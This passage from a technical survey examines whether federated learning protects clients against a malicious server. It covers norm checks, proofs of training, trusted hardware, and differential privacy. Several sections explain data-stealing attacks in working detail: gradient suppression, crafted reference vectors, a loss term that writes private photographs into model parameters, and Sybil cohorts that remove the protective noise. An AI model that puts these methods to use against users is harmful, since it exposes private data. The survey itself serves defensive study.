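To set a sensible bound, the server also needs to know how large honest updates are. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that clients report the lengths of their updates and that the server set the bound at 1.5 times the median, which stays reliable as long as fewer than half the clients lie. Lycklama and colleagues consider the loss of privacy marginal, but that assumes the server has not manipulated the model. In the one-parameter example, the clients would report 2, 2 and 8, which are their gradients without the signs. In a large network, a malicious server could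 craft the model so that the length of a client's update depends mainly on whether the client has a particular example. Lycklama and colleagues mention that cryptographic protocols can compute a median privately. AlphaFL hides both the bound and the results of the L2 check from the servers.

Some filters compare each update with a reference vector from the server, which is riskier. In *RFLPA*, Mai, Yan and Pang (2024) have the server compute a reference gradient g₀ from a small dataset it trusts. Clients scale their updates to the same length as g₀, and the server learns the cosine of the angle between each update and g₀. It uses this value to decide how much weight the client gets. If the server instead sends a vector with a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else, the cosine is

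gᵢⱼ / ‖gᵢ‖

which is entry j of client i's gradient divided by the gradient's length. In the keyboard model, this would again show whether the user typed a certain word.

Clients would probably notice a reference vector with a single non-zero entry. They would have more trouble noticing one that the server computed from a photograph it was looking for, because it would look like any other gradient. An unusually high cosine between a client's gradient and that reference would suggest that the client has the photograph. Mai and colleagues prove that the server learns only the overall gradient and the clients' scores, but the theorem does not limit what the scores reveal when the server chooses the reference.

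### Excluding clients

A server that may reject invalid inputs can also reject valid ones. If it falsely reports that every client except the target and a few colluding clients sent invalid inputs, the sum contains only one honest update. A malicious server can do this even if it sends every client the same model.

A minimum cohort size prevents this only if someone other than the malicious server enforces it. In ELSA, the honest server refuses to reveal a sum of fewer than τ updates. If 100 of 1,000 clients are malicious and τ is 600, any sum it reveals includes at least 500 honest updates. Lehmkuhl and colleagues note a trade-off in systems like Heli, where clients contact only one server in each round. If the servers agree to continue when up to t clients are offline, a malicious server can always exclude t clients unnoticed.

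In Armadillo's published steps, committee members count the clients before the server tells them whom to exclude, but not afterwards. A malicious server could therefore exclude everyone except its target, and the committee would help it decrypt the target's update. Ma and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the server follows the protocol. To protect clients from a malicious server, committee members would at least have to count again after the exclusions and check the evidence for each exclusion.

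### Tying each proof to one model

A proof would be more useful if it identified the model the client used. In many of these systems, the client derives the proof's random challenges by hashing its commitments. If the client also included the round number and a hash of its model in the input to that hash, the proof would be valid only for that model in that round.

Including a hash of the model in each proof would not help while the server alone checks the proofs. The server knows which model it sent to each client, so it can check each proof against that model's hash and continue its attack. The hashes become useful when another party requires them to match. With two servers, the honest one could reject any proof whose hash does not match its own copy of the model.

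With a single server, a committee could compare the clients' models. Ma and colleagues suggest that Armadillo's clients send hashes of their models to the committee, which would exclude clients whose hashes differ from the majority's. In gradient suppression, most clients hold the silenced model, so the committee would exclude the target and keep its update out of the sum.

The committee must require more than half of all clients to report the same hash, and should not just accept the most common one. Suppose the server controls 100 of 1,000 clients and sends every honest client a different model. If the 100 clients it controls all report the same hash as one targeted honest client, that hash is the most common, with 101 reports, and the target is the only honest client in the sum. If the committee requires 501 matching hashes, at least 401 must come from honest clients. Clients must also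 sign their hashes.

Like any comparison of models, this would not stop the server from sending everyone the same crafted model, so clients would still need evidence of how the model was computed. Norm bounds could provide part of that evidence if the client software fixed the bound and an independent auditor checked the proofs before clients trained on the next model. With RoFL, one machine would need more than five hours per round to check proofs from 1,000 clients at 19 seconds each. ACORN's proofs would suit an auditor better because they are much shorter and can be checked in batches.

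## Can it be verified that a client trained as it should?

A client can prove that its update is within the permitted size even if it made up the numbers, resent last week's update or trained on the wrong model. A *proof of training* is a zero-knowledge proof that the client obtained its update by running a stated procedure on data it had committed to. Such proofs make clients follow instructions, but this protects privacy only if the instructions are safe.

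### The statement to prove

Until now, U(θ, D) has stood for the whole training procedure. A proof has to spell out what goes into it:

u = P(θ, h, r, D)

Here P is the training program, θ the parameters the client received, h the settings (such as the learning rate and the number of local steps), r the randomness that selects the batches, and D the client's data. The client publishes commitments to u, r and D, and proves that the hidden values satisfy the equation for the public P, θ and h.

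| Part of the statement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Update u | Proving one update and submitting another |
| Program P | Skipping the training or pursuing a different goal |
| Parameters θ | Training on an old or altered model |
| Settings h | Gaining influence through a huge learning rate |
| Randomness r | Picking the batches that push the model in a desired direction |
| Data D | Swapping in different data from round to round |

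The commitment to u must match the input to secure aggregation, or the first row fails. The statement also needs the round number. Without it, a client could resubmit its first update if the server sent the same θ twice. In *SoK*, a review of integrity claims in federated learning, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) therefore treat freshness as separate from correct training and from the link to the data.

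### Invented data and chosen batches

In the one-parameter example, a malicious client submitted −120 to move θ towards the attacker's target. A proof of training alone does not prevent this, because the client can commit to an invented example. At θ = 1, its real example, (2, 1), gives a gradient of 2, but the invented example (1, 121) gives (1 − 121) · 1 = −120, and the proof is valid. The program therefore has to limit the data or clip the update. If it accepts only x from 0 to 4 and y from 0 to 10, the lowest gradient the client can reach at θ = 1 is −24.

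George, Mishra and Abidin (2026), in *PoCoFL*, acknowledge that a proof about committed data does not show that the data is genuine or representative. They suggest that clients register a commitment to their dataset when they join, so that all later proofs refer to the same data. This prevents a client from switching datasets later, but the client can still register made-up data. For example, a Sybil client could register the single example (0, 0), whose gradient is zero for every θ, and produce valid proofs about zero updates in every round.

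*End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (Lee, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to the source of the data. Devices hold certificates, and clients prove that their data is authentic without disclosing it or the certificate. This suits sensors better than keyboards, since nobody can certify that a typed sentence was sincere, though a certified camera can still photograph a screen instead of a real scene.

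The choice of random seed needs similar care. A client that draws its own seed can try many and keep the one whose batches suit it best. If the server chose the seed, it would know which examples the client used together, and it could subtract any noise that the program generated from that seed. It is safer to derive the seed from both a secret that the client committed to when it joined and a public random number released only when the round begins. Then neither side can steer the seed, and the server cannot predict it.

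### Turning gradient descent into equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, while training uses fractions. The usual solution is fixed-point arithmetic. At a scale of 1,000, the program stores 1.2 as 1,200 and 0.5 as 500. Their product is 600,000, so the program divides by 1,000 to get 600, which stands for 0.6. When the division leaves a remainder, the client proves that the remainder is between 0 and 999. Ordinary floating-point training rounds differently, so the client also has to use fixed-point arithmetic to compute the update it submits.

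Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, in both the forward pass and the backward pass, which computes gradients. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms. The *sumcheck* protocol lets a client prove that such a sum is correct without the verifier adding up the terms. Suppose the client has committed to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and claims that they add up to 10. The formula T(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b gives these four numbers when a and b are each 0 or 1.

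1. The client sends the line T(a, 0) + T(a, 1) = 3 + 4a. The verifier checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random a, say 5, where the line equals 23. The client sends T(5, b) = 11 + b, and the verifier checks that 11 + 12 = 23.
3. The verifier picks a random b, say 7, where the new line equals 18. It then checks this one value, T(5, 7) = 18, against the commitment.

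A client that claimed a sum of 11 would have to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random choice among the enormous number of possible values almost certainly leads to a contradiction later. For a million numbers, the verifier makes 20 random choices instead of a million additions. (Matrix products turn the lines into parabolas, and the zero-knowledge version hides them.)

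Non-linear functions do not fit this pattern. To prove a ReLU, the client has to show whether its input is positive, for example by committing to the input's binary digits. For exponentials and square roots, the client can use a *lookup*, in which the parties publish a table of inputs and outputs and the client proves that its own pair appears in it.

Local training repeats all this at every step. The proof for step j shows that the committed θ(j+1) follows from the committed θ(j), so a client that takes 20 steps would normally send 20 proofs. With *recursion*, each new proof also establishes that the previous one was valid, so the client sends only the last proof for the verifier to check.

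### From logistic regression to language models

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues (2023) with formulating the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training and measuring which parts of training account for most of the proof's overhead. Their practical protocol handled logistic regression, a model far simpler than a neural network.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system for image classifiers that combines sumcheck with recursion. For VGG-11, a network with 10 million parameters, and batches of 16, an early version took 22 minutes to prove one step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a later figure of about 15 minutes. The proof is 1.36 megabytes however many steps it covers, and it takes 103 milliseconds to verify. Checking 1,000 clients one after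 another would therefore take under two minutes, compared with more than five hours for RoFL's much simpler norm proofs.

*zkDL* (2023) reports far faster proving, at under a second per step for an eight-layer network of the same size with batches of 64. The two times are not directly comparable because zkDL ran on graphics cards and Kaizen's figure includes the recursion. According to *VeriLoRA* (2025), zkDL gains much of its speed from a special protocol for ReLU and from proving many parts of the training in parallel.

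Fine-tuning with LoRA makes it feasible to prove the training of language models, because the client has to prove changes only to the small matrices that LoRA trains. VeriLoRA presents the first proof system for this method. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that, for texts of 2,048 tokens and matrices of rank 8, proving each step took 16.8 seconds and 23.6 gigabytes of memory. With rank 16, it took 31.2 seconds and 37.9 gigabytes. The proof for one step is 220 kilobytes, and a final proof for the whole run is 4.1 megabytes.

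Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques. Their system proves only how well a finished model performs. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer cannot tune the model to the test. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion.

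George and colleagues apply a similar idea to federated learning. Clients prove that their local model meets an agreed condition, such as a maximum loss on data they have committed to. In a simulation with poisoned contributions, the shared model's accuracy after 100 rounds was 49.4% with this rule and 33.1% without it. But a client can pass such a test no matter how it produced its update.

The table compares the computing time for a client that takes 20 local steps.

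| Source | What the client proves | Measured time | Time for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Every training step, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per step | About 7 hours |
| *zkDL* | Every training step, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per step | Under 20 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Every LoRA step, rank 8 | 16.8 seconds per step | 5.6 minutes |
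| George and colleagues | Loss on committed data, small images | 80 seconds per update | 80 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Loss on an auditor's texts, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds per audit | 131 seconds |

Like rules for valid updates, performance tests can leak data if the server chooses them. Liang and colleagues point out that an auditor can ask for a model's loss on a single text, and that a low value suggests the model has memorised it. If a server could request this loss for each client's local model, it would learn which clients probably hold the text, so the clients would have to agree on the test in advance.

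### One round on a phone

These measurements come from machines much more powerful than phones. If a phone is roughly five times slower than the machine that ran Kaizen and 50 times slower than a data-centre graphics card, proving 20 training steps on it would take about 37 hours with Kaizen, or 25 hours using the later figure. At zkDL's speed, it would take up to 17 minutes, if the phone had enough memory. The LoRA proofs would not fit in a phone's memory, since few phones have even 16 gigabytes.

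FedSGD is more promising, because the client computes only one gradient. On the same assumptions, the proof would take nearly two hours with Kaizen and under a minute with zkDL. A phone that trains overnight while charging could finish either proof, but the other clients in its cohort would have to wait, and more of them would drop out. Hospitals and banks are more realistic users because they have better hardware and fewer partners. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs designed specifically for federated training, with results that outsiders can check.

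*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) shortens the wait by letting clients submit updates first and prove them in the background. Clients have two epochs to supply a proof before a missing one has consequences. As with VeriFL's delayed checks, that may be too late if a malicious client has planted crafted parameters.

### Hardware that vouches for the program

Trusted execution environments are much faster than proofs. The hardware isolates the training program from the machine's owner and signs an *attestation*, a statement that identifies the program by its hash. OpenFL, for example, runs federated learning in Intel SGX enclaves, and the server can check each client's attestation when the client first connects.

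Zhang and Yu's TrustFL reduces the work further by checking only some rounds. Clients commit to their completed rounds before they learn which ones the server will check. A fixed rule selects different data for each round, so clients cannot reuse an old update. Sampling works well against clients that often skip work. If a client skips a tenth of its rounds, 20 random checks will expose it 88% of the time. Rare cheating is much harder to detect, and five random checks would catch a client that cheats once in 100 rounds only 5% of the time.

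*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the usual approach. Attestation at the start identifies the program, but typically not the data or what happened during training. It also relies on the hardware to protect secrets, so a client that extracts the key of its attested connection, for instance through a side channel, can send any update and still appear to be running the approved program.

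*Exclaves*, used in place of enclaves, protect a program from tampering but need not hide anything from the machine's owner. Only the hardware holds the signing key, and for every operation it signs a record containing hashes of the input, the code and the output. For example, if a hospital must remove names from patient data before training, one signed record covers the cleaning and another covers the training. The hash of the cleaned data appears as the output in the first and the input in the second. If the hospital skips the cleaning, the training record has an input that no cleaning operation produced. An auditor joins all the records into a graph that leads from the original datasets to the final model.

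Running everything this way reduced training speed by less than 12%. The design needs small changes to the manufacturers' firmware, so Guo and colleagues tested a version with slightly weaker guarantees on existing AMD server processors.

A client doesn't need secrecy on its own machine, because the data there is already its own. But the operator of the server's exclave could read any update that arrived unprotected, so the clients would still need secure aggregation. The graph can expose a server that sends different models to different clients, an attack that Guo and colleagues include in their threat model. However, an auditor who reads the graph only after training will discover the attack too late to protect the data.

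### When another machine does the training

A device too weak to train, let alone prove that it trained correctly, may hand the work to a gateway or a cloud service. *SoK* (Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 29 such systems, of which 10 delegate all of the training and 19 delegate only part. In one of them, OF-RAN, the client sends its data to a nearby node, and other nodes train local models and submit the updates on the client's behalf.

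Many safeguards in this setting show who sent a result but not how the sender computed it. In an experiment with Raspberry Pi computers, Alkharsh and colleagues found that message authentication rejected altered messages but did not establish that the executor had performed the prescribed computation. A system that verifies an outsourced gradient may still not verify that it belongs to the current round. They conclude from their survey that mechanisms that prove one step between the owner's data and the accepted update often leave others unproven.

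They therefore recommend judging each system against a full *task commitment*, which specifies the data owner, the round, the authorised input, the current model, the permitted procedure and the machines allowed to run it. This largely matches the equation u = P(θ, h, r, D), but adds which machines may run P.

Delegating the proof to a cloud service does not solve the phone's problem either. A machine ordinarily needs the training data to produce a proof of training, so the phone would have to reveal to the service the data that federated learning was supposed to keep on the device.

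### Correct training on a crafted model

Proofs of training do not stop gradient suppression, for the same reason that norm proofs do not. The non-target clients send zeros because that is the correct result of training on the models they received, so every proof is valid and the sum still reveals the target's update.

If the statement being proved specifies one set of model parameters θ for the whole cohort, and the clients or an independent auditor check it, the server can no longer send different models to different clients. It can still send everyone the same crafted model, because a proof about the clients' training does not establish how the server obtained the parameters.

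Requiring proofs of training can make it harder for clients to protect themselves. MineGrad, the attack on LoRA fine-tuning, failed when clients clipped their gradients. Under ordinary secure aggregation, a client could clip its gradients or add noise on its own initiative, and the server would probably not notice. With proofs of training, any client that did this would fail the check unless the official program included these steps, and the server could then exclude it.

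### A training program that steals data

A server that writes the program does not need a crafted model. Li, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *FedCVESA*, add a term to the loss function on targeted clients:

loss = ordinary loss − γ · correlation(w, d)

Here d lists the pixel values of a private image, w is an equally long list of the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the attack. Training lowers the loss, so it raises the correlation and gradually writes the image into the parameters. If three pixels are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the parameters in w might settle at −0.02, 0.06 and 0.02. The server rescales these to the range 0 to 1 and gets 0, 1 and 0.5, which is the original pattern with more contrast.

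Averaging would normally blur the image, so the server copies the chosen parameters directly from the target's update and averages only the rest. It spreads these parameters across the network to limit the damage to any one layer. A small colour photograph needs 3,072 parameters, a tiny share of the 11 million in the ResNet-18 network that Li and colleagues used.

They simulated 10 clients over 100 rounds and stole one photograph from each of five clients. In the best case, the recovered pixels differed from the originals by about 5% on average. The model's accuracy stayed at about 81% as they varied the strength of the attack, so poor performance would not have revealed the attack. In a larger test, they stole 50 photographs from each of the 10 clients. The average error was about 16%, and the model's accuracy was nearly the same.

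As published, the attack requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. But a server that controls the program can get around this by instructing all the other clients to leave the parameters chosen for the target unchanged, then subtracting their known values from the sum. A cruder program could have the target send its first photograph as its update and every other client send zeros. A proof of training or an attestation would certify that the clients had run either program faithfully.

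### Who approves the program?

Someone other than the server therefore has to approve P. In a hospital consortium, the members can approve it together before training starts, much as George and colleagues have participants fix their policies in advance. This is harder for phones, because the company that runs the server often writes the app as well. An independent reviewer could inspect the source code and publish the hash of the approved version, and the phone's operating system could refuse to run any other version.

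The approval has to cover everything that affects the update, including the loss function, the rule that selects the data and the permitted settings. Approving a general-purpose program that accepts a loss function from the server each round would guarantee little. The settings also have to be the same for the whole cohort, or the server could use them to suppress some clients' updates.

A client can enforce these rules for itself by refusing to run anything else, without proofs or special hardware. It needs proofs only for what other clients do. Their behavior affects its privacy when the approved program tells each client to add part of the noise that hides them all, since a client that omits its share weakens everyone's protection. Clients can prove that they added their noise, but Liang and colleagues cite a figure of about 100 hours for proving differentially private training on CIFAR-10.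 A proof also cannot show that a client kept its noise secret. A Sybil client could add the required noise and report it to the server, which would subtract it from the sum.

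## Does differential privacy hold whatever model the server sends?

A client can limit what the server learns about it even if it cannot judge the model it receives. Before secure aggregation, the client shortens its update to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise. With these two steps, differential privacy bounds what the server can learn, whether or not it crafted the model's parameters. But the bound depends on the total noise in the sum. When each client adds only part of that noise, a server that fills the cohort with Sybil clients can remove nearly all of it.

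### The guarantee for one client

The differential privacy bound in the joint definition of security uses ε and δ to limit how much can leak. It compares a training run that uses a client's data with one in which the client contributes only zeros before noise, and it must hold in both directions. If δ is negligible, what the server sees can change the odds that the client's data was used by a factor of at most about 2.7 when ε = 1, and about 3,000 when ε = 8.

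This protects all of a client's data at once. A weaker version protects one record at a time, such as a single photograph, so the server may still learn what most of a client's photographs have in common. Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou (2024), in *DMM*, call the first version user-level privacy and the second example-level privacy.

### Who adds the noise

Suppose 1,000 clients each clip their updates to length 1, and every entry of the sum should carry noise with a standard deviation of 10. *DisAgg* distinguishes three ways to add this noise. The variances of independent noise add, so if each of the 1,000 clients adds independent noise with standard deviation s, the noise in the sum has standard deviation s·√1000.

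| Scheme | Noise each client adds | Noise in the sum | Whom a client must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central: the server adds noise after summing | 0 | 10 | The server |
| Local: each client adds enough for itself | 10 | 316 | Nobody else |
| Distributed: each client adds a share | 0.316 | 10 | Enough of the other clients |

Central noise does not protect a client from a malicious server, because the server receives the exact sum and can keep it. Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues note in *Secure Stateful Aggregation* that Google's keyboard training had this limit even with an honest server. The noise protected users from people who saw the finished model, but Google's internal view was not differentially private.

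Even if the server adds the noise, it can remove the protection by repeating the calculation. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. If the server draws fresh noise each time, it can average the results until the noise fades. If it must reuse the same noise, it can run the calculation once with the target and once without, then subtract one result from the other. Central noise therefore helps only if clients can verify both the noise and the number of runs. Adding the noise inside trusted hardware is meant to make this possible.

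### Why the model makes no difference

With distributed noise, client i submits

yᵢ = clip(U(θᵢ, Dᵢ)) + zᵢ, where clip(u) = u · min(1, C / ‖u‖)

Here C is the maximum length, and each entry of zᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/√n. The server learns only the sum of the yᵢ.

Let v be client 1's clipped update, s the sum of the other clipped updates, and Z the total noise. The server sees s + v + Z if client 1's data is included and s + Z if it is not. These have Gaussian distributions of the same shape, with centres ‖v‖ apart. How well anyone can tell them apart depends only on ‖v‖/σ, and ‖v‖ is at most C.

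This completes the proof, which doesn't depend on the parameters the server sends. The server can choose θ₁ to give v any direction, but v's length can't exceed C. It can change s through the other parameters, but that shifts both distributions by the same amount. In the one-parameter example with C = 1, the server could send client 1 θ = 1,000 to produce a gradient of 997, and the client would still submit 1 plus noise.

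*Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024) explicitly states that its analysis holds even for adversarially chosen models. *Distributed HDMM* (2025) applies similar reasoning to statistical queries. There, the server supplies a matrix that determines what clients measure, and a malicious server could choose one that makes the answers depend more heavily on one client. The privacy guarantee still holds because each client calculates this sensitivity itself.

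The client's software must fix C, σ and the assumed number of clients. If the server could tell 1,000 clients that a million were taking part, each would add noise of only 0.01, and the total noise would be 0.316. Secure aggregation also works with whole numbers, and rounding can make a clipped update slightly longer, so Bienstock and colleagues calculate the noise from a corrected length.

The privacy bound covers only what passes through clipping and noise. If a client also reports its number of examples or the running averages of a normalisation layer, it has to protect those values too. A client that withdraws because a model behaves oddly on its data also gives the server information that the bound doesn't cover.

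### Rounds chosen one after another

Composition theorems cover a server that studies each noisy sum before choosing the next model. If each round adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, T rounds reveal no more about a client than a single round with noise of σ/√T. In the example, where σ is 10, 100 rounds are equivalent to one round with noise of 1. Each client therefore has to limit how often it takes part, since a malicious server could select it every time.

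Many published values of ε are low because researchers calculated them assuming that the server does not know who took part. If each client joins a round with probability q and the server cannot tell who joined, a small ε for that round shrinks to roughly q·ε. Talwar and colleagues consider 2,500 rounds, with each client joining 2% of them and noise of 5.1 times the clipping length. They calculate an ε of 0.8 if participation is secret and about 8.3 if the server knows who joined. If a client joins every round, ε exceeds 100. The 0.8 figure does not apply to the standard protocol, because the server picks the cohort.

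### When the noise is missing

Gradient suppression does not remove distributed noise. The 999 silenced clients have gradients of zero, but each still adds noise of 0.316, so the total remains 10. The target's update is the only one in the sum, but it is masked by as much noise as in an honest round. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues make this point about the attack by Pasquini and colleagues in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023).

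Clients under the server's control are more dangerous because they can leave out their noise or report it to the server. The table shows how protection falls in the example. The third column assumes that the server must decide whether the target sent a particular update of length 1 or only zeros, and that both are equally likely beforehand.

| Clients whose noise the server does not know | Total noise | Server guesses correctly | ε for one round, with δ = 10⁻⁸ |
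|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 52% | 0.5 |
| 500 | 7.07 | 53% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.16 | 56% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 69% | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.316 | 94% | 22 |

Losing half the noise sources does little harm. But if the server groups its target with 999 Sybil clients, the target is left with only its own share of the noise, which was never meant to protect it alone.

### An attack with fake clients

Boenisch and colleagues built this attack against a system with both secure aggregation and distributed noise. Their server controls only a small fraction of registered clients. It behaves honestly in most rounds, so the model still trains well.

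1. It selects one target and fills the other M − 1 places in the cohort with Sybil clients.
2. It sends out a model with the trap weights from their earlier paper, which make many neurons respond to only a few images.
3. The Sybil clients submit zeros without noise. The target clips its gradient to length c and adds noise of σ·c/√(M − 1).
4. The server divides each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, which gives noisy copies of the target's images.
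5. It discards the noisiest copies, groups the rest by similarity and averages each group.

The last step works because trap weights expose the same image many times, in up to 70 of the 1,000 neurons. The noise differs from copy to copy, so averaging reduces it. The researchers chose trap weights over the binning attack of Fowl and colleagues partly because binning gives only one copy of each image.

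With 100 clients per round, c = 1 and σ = 0.1, the target added noise of about 0.01. The server recovered recognisable small photographs from batches of 10 and 20. It also recovered text from film reviews by matching each noisy word vector to the nearest real one.

Another test varied the number of honest clients in a cohort of 50 clients with 20 images each. The figures are the share of the target's images for which at least one neuron's gradient came from that image alone.

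| Honest clients, including the target | Images isolated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 0% |

The paper's text gives 95% for the first row. An isolated image may still be unclear. The average signal-to-noise ratio in the first row was only 0.015, and the grouping step discards copies with a ratio below 1.

The noise in these demonstrations was also weak. The promised total was 0.1 times the clipping length, a hundredth of the noise in the 1,000-client example, which would provide almost no formal privacy even if every client were honest. The pictures therefore do not show that a system with strong noise would leak photographs this clear. But however much noise is promised, a client surrounded by Sybils has only 1/√n of it.

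The model determines how much that remaining share of noise hides. If an update of length 1 is spread evenly over a million entries, each entry is 0.001 and is hidden by noise of 0.316. A malicious server can instead concentrate the update in fewer entries. Boenisch and colleagues add an output class that never occurs in the data and connect it strongly to only a tenth of the neurons. The error produces large gradients in those neurons and small ones elsewhere. The whole update can stay within the clipping length, so the images in the chosen neurons stand out more clearly.

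Filling a cohort with fake devices takes money and access, but Google has shown that it is possible. Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google's researchers added 189 artificial devices to the live training of its keyboard to study what language models memorise. They also consider a few colluding employees a realistic threat. They advise people to take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise on their own to protect themselves.

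### Keeping enough honest noise in the sum

Clients can allow for some missing noise by adding more than an equal share. If a fraction γ of the cohort may leave out its noise, each client adds σ/√(n·(1 − γ)). Ball and colleagues describe this as a standard trick, and *DP-Hype* (2025) proposes extra noise for the same reason when clients vote on training settings. In the example, allowing for half the cohort to leave out its noise raises each share from 0.316 to 0.447, and the total to 14.1 if every client adds its share.

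The allowance must also cover dropouts. With 1,000 clients, 333 of them colluding, and a threshold of 667, the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues guarantees only 334 honest inputs in the sum, so each client needs to add noise of 0.547. To withstand 999 Sybils, each client must add the full 10, as it would under local differential privacy.

An assumed limit on Sybils must be enforced, and a key directory can't do this if the server can register its fake clients before training begins. Talwar and colleagues require every contribution to carry an anonymous token. One party checks that the device is genuine and limits how many tokens it gets, without learning what the tokens are for. Another party issues the tokens without learning who receives them. An attacker then needs roughly one real device for each false contribution. This protection fails if the company that runs the training can also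 vouch for devices that don't exist.

Their design also takes the choice of cohort away from the server. Each device decides at random whether to join, then sends its contribution through relays that hide its identity. Two servers aggregate the contributions, and neither releases a sum that covers too few of them. They can also reject a batch if contributions arrive at more than twice the expected rate. If contributions from genuine devices keep arriving at the normal rate, they make up at least half of any accepted batch, and ε increases by a factor of about √2. The guarantees hold only if at least one server is honest.

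The server could try to bypass the random selection by inviting only devices with some rare characteristic. Talwar and colleagues therefore suggest publishing all invitations and allowing only criteria that many devices meet.

Another option is for the servers to add the noise, so that Sybil clients have none to withhold. In the simplest version, each of two servers adds the full amount, so the noise from one honest server is enough. This raises the total noise from 10 to 14.1. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) uses three servers that each contribute noise, with checks designed to catch one malicious server that samples its noise wrongly or alters the sum. Using server noise replaces the Sybil problem with the familiar one of finding independent organisations to run the servers.

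A client's privacy depends on its own clipping, regardless of the length of the updates other clients submit. Proofs that clients clipped their updates therefore do not add to this protection, but they stop malicious clients from spoiling the sum.

### One known client

Even when all 1,000 clients add noise, the server can use gradient suppression to choose whose update the sum depends on. Differential privacy limits how much the server learns about that client, but it does not hide which client in the cohort the update came from.

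This matters most when ε is large. With ε = 8, the formal guarantee allows the server to become nearly certain of a fact about a client. The server can remove the extra protection people may expect because their update is one of a thousand. It can also select the same target repeatedly. After 100 rounds in the example, it would identify the right candidate update up to 69% of the time instead of 52%, unless the target had stopped taking part.

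A server can use the same method on a small group. Suppose 20 clients work for one company and their data reflects a shared secret. The server silences the other 980 and crafts the model so that the secret pushes all 20 updates in the same direction. Their combined signal can reach 20, against noise of 10, which lets the server guess correctly up to 84% of the time. The bound still holds, since it applies to each individual rather than to the group. Comparing models is therefore still useful even when clients add noise.

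### What the noise costs

If the clients' noise adds up to a standard deviation of 10 in a sum over 1,000 clients, the noise in each entry of the average has a standard deviation of 0.01. With local noise, where each client adds that much on its own, the figure is 0.316, and reducing it to 0.01 would take a million clients per round. Distributed noise is therefore more practical for large cohorts than for small groups such as hospital consortia, which have fewer updates over which to spread it.

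Recent measurements of lost accuracy vary widely.

- *EFFEKT* (2026) tests local noise on photographs of cars. Accuracy was 43.0% without noise, 39.6% at ε = 50, 39.0% at ε = 10 and 35.6% at ε = 5.
- In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026), the best method for fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa averaged 88.4% on four tasks without privacy and 86.6% at ε = 1.
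- *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) also fine-tunes language models. On a test of reasoning about hypothetical situations, one training method fell from 40.9% to 25.0% at ε = 25.

In the last two studies, the largest ε goes with the larger loss of accuracy, so ε alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the task, the amount of data and the unit of protection, because protecting one record takes less noise than protecting a whole client. The reported ε depends in turn on what the server is assumed to know. *EFFEKT* gets a lower ε by assuming that a tenth of the clients are selected at random in each round. The same noise gives a weaker guarantee against a server that knows which clients it selected.

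### Noise that cancels earlier noise

Distributed noise has usually produced less accurate models than central noise because each cohort adds fresh noise that stays in the model. After 1,023 rounds, the running total of all updates carries noise of about 32σ. A trusted server can do better by cancelling some of the old noise as it adds new noise. Suppose x₁ to x₄ are the sums from four rounds and z₁ to z₄ are independent noise.

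| Round | Running total released |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ + z₁ |
| 2 | x₁ + x₂ + z₂ |
| 3 | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + z₂ + z₃ |
| 4 | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + z₄ |

The last total contains one piece of noise instead of four, but each piece must be larger because x₁ now contributes to three values, which have separate noise z₁, z₂ and z₄. Over 1,024 rounds, each sum contributes to at most 11 such values, and each total contains at most 10 pieces of noise. The noisiest total then has noise of about 10.5σ instead of 32σ. Newer methods find better combinations of noise by numerical optimisation.

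The server needs x₄ + z₄ − z₂ − z₃ to get from the third total to the fourth. But the clients that generated z₂ and z₃ have gone offline, and the server must not know either value. Ball and colleagues solve this with *secure stateful aggregation*, which keeps encrypted sums from one round to the next and reveals only permitted combinations of them.

The server stores the encrypted sums. The clients in each cohort hold shares of one secret key, and before leaving they split their shares again among the next cohort. Because the encryption allows addition, the server can combine the ciphertexts for z₂ and z₃ with the new ones. The current clients then help it decrypt only the combination. Other clients hold backup shares in case someone drops out.

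With 1,000 rounds, 1,000 clients per round and updates of ten million 16-bit entries, a client sends the server 34.9 megabytes, or 1.74 times the size of its unencrypted update. Ball and colleagues prove that the protocol is secure even if the server and a limited fraction of each cohort pool what they see, as long as they follow the protocol. They suspect that it also withstands malicious behaviour, given a trusted key directory and a trustworthy way to choose participants. They leave resistance to Sybil clients to future work.

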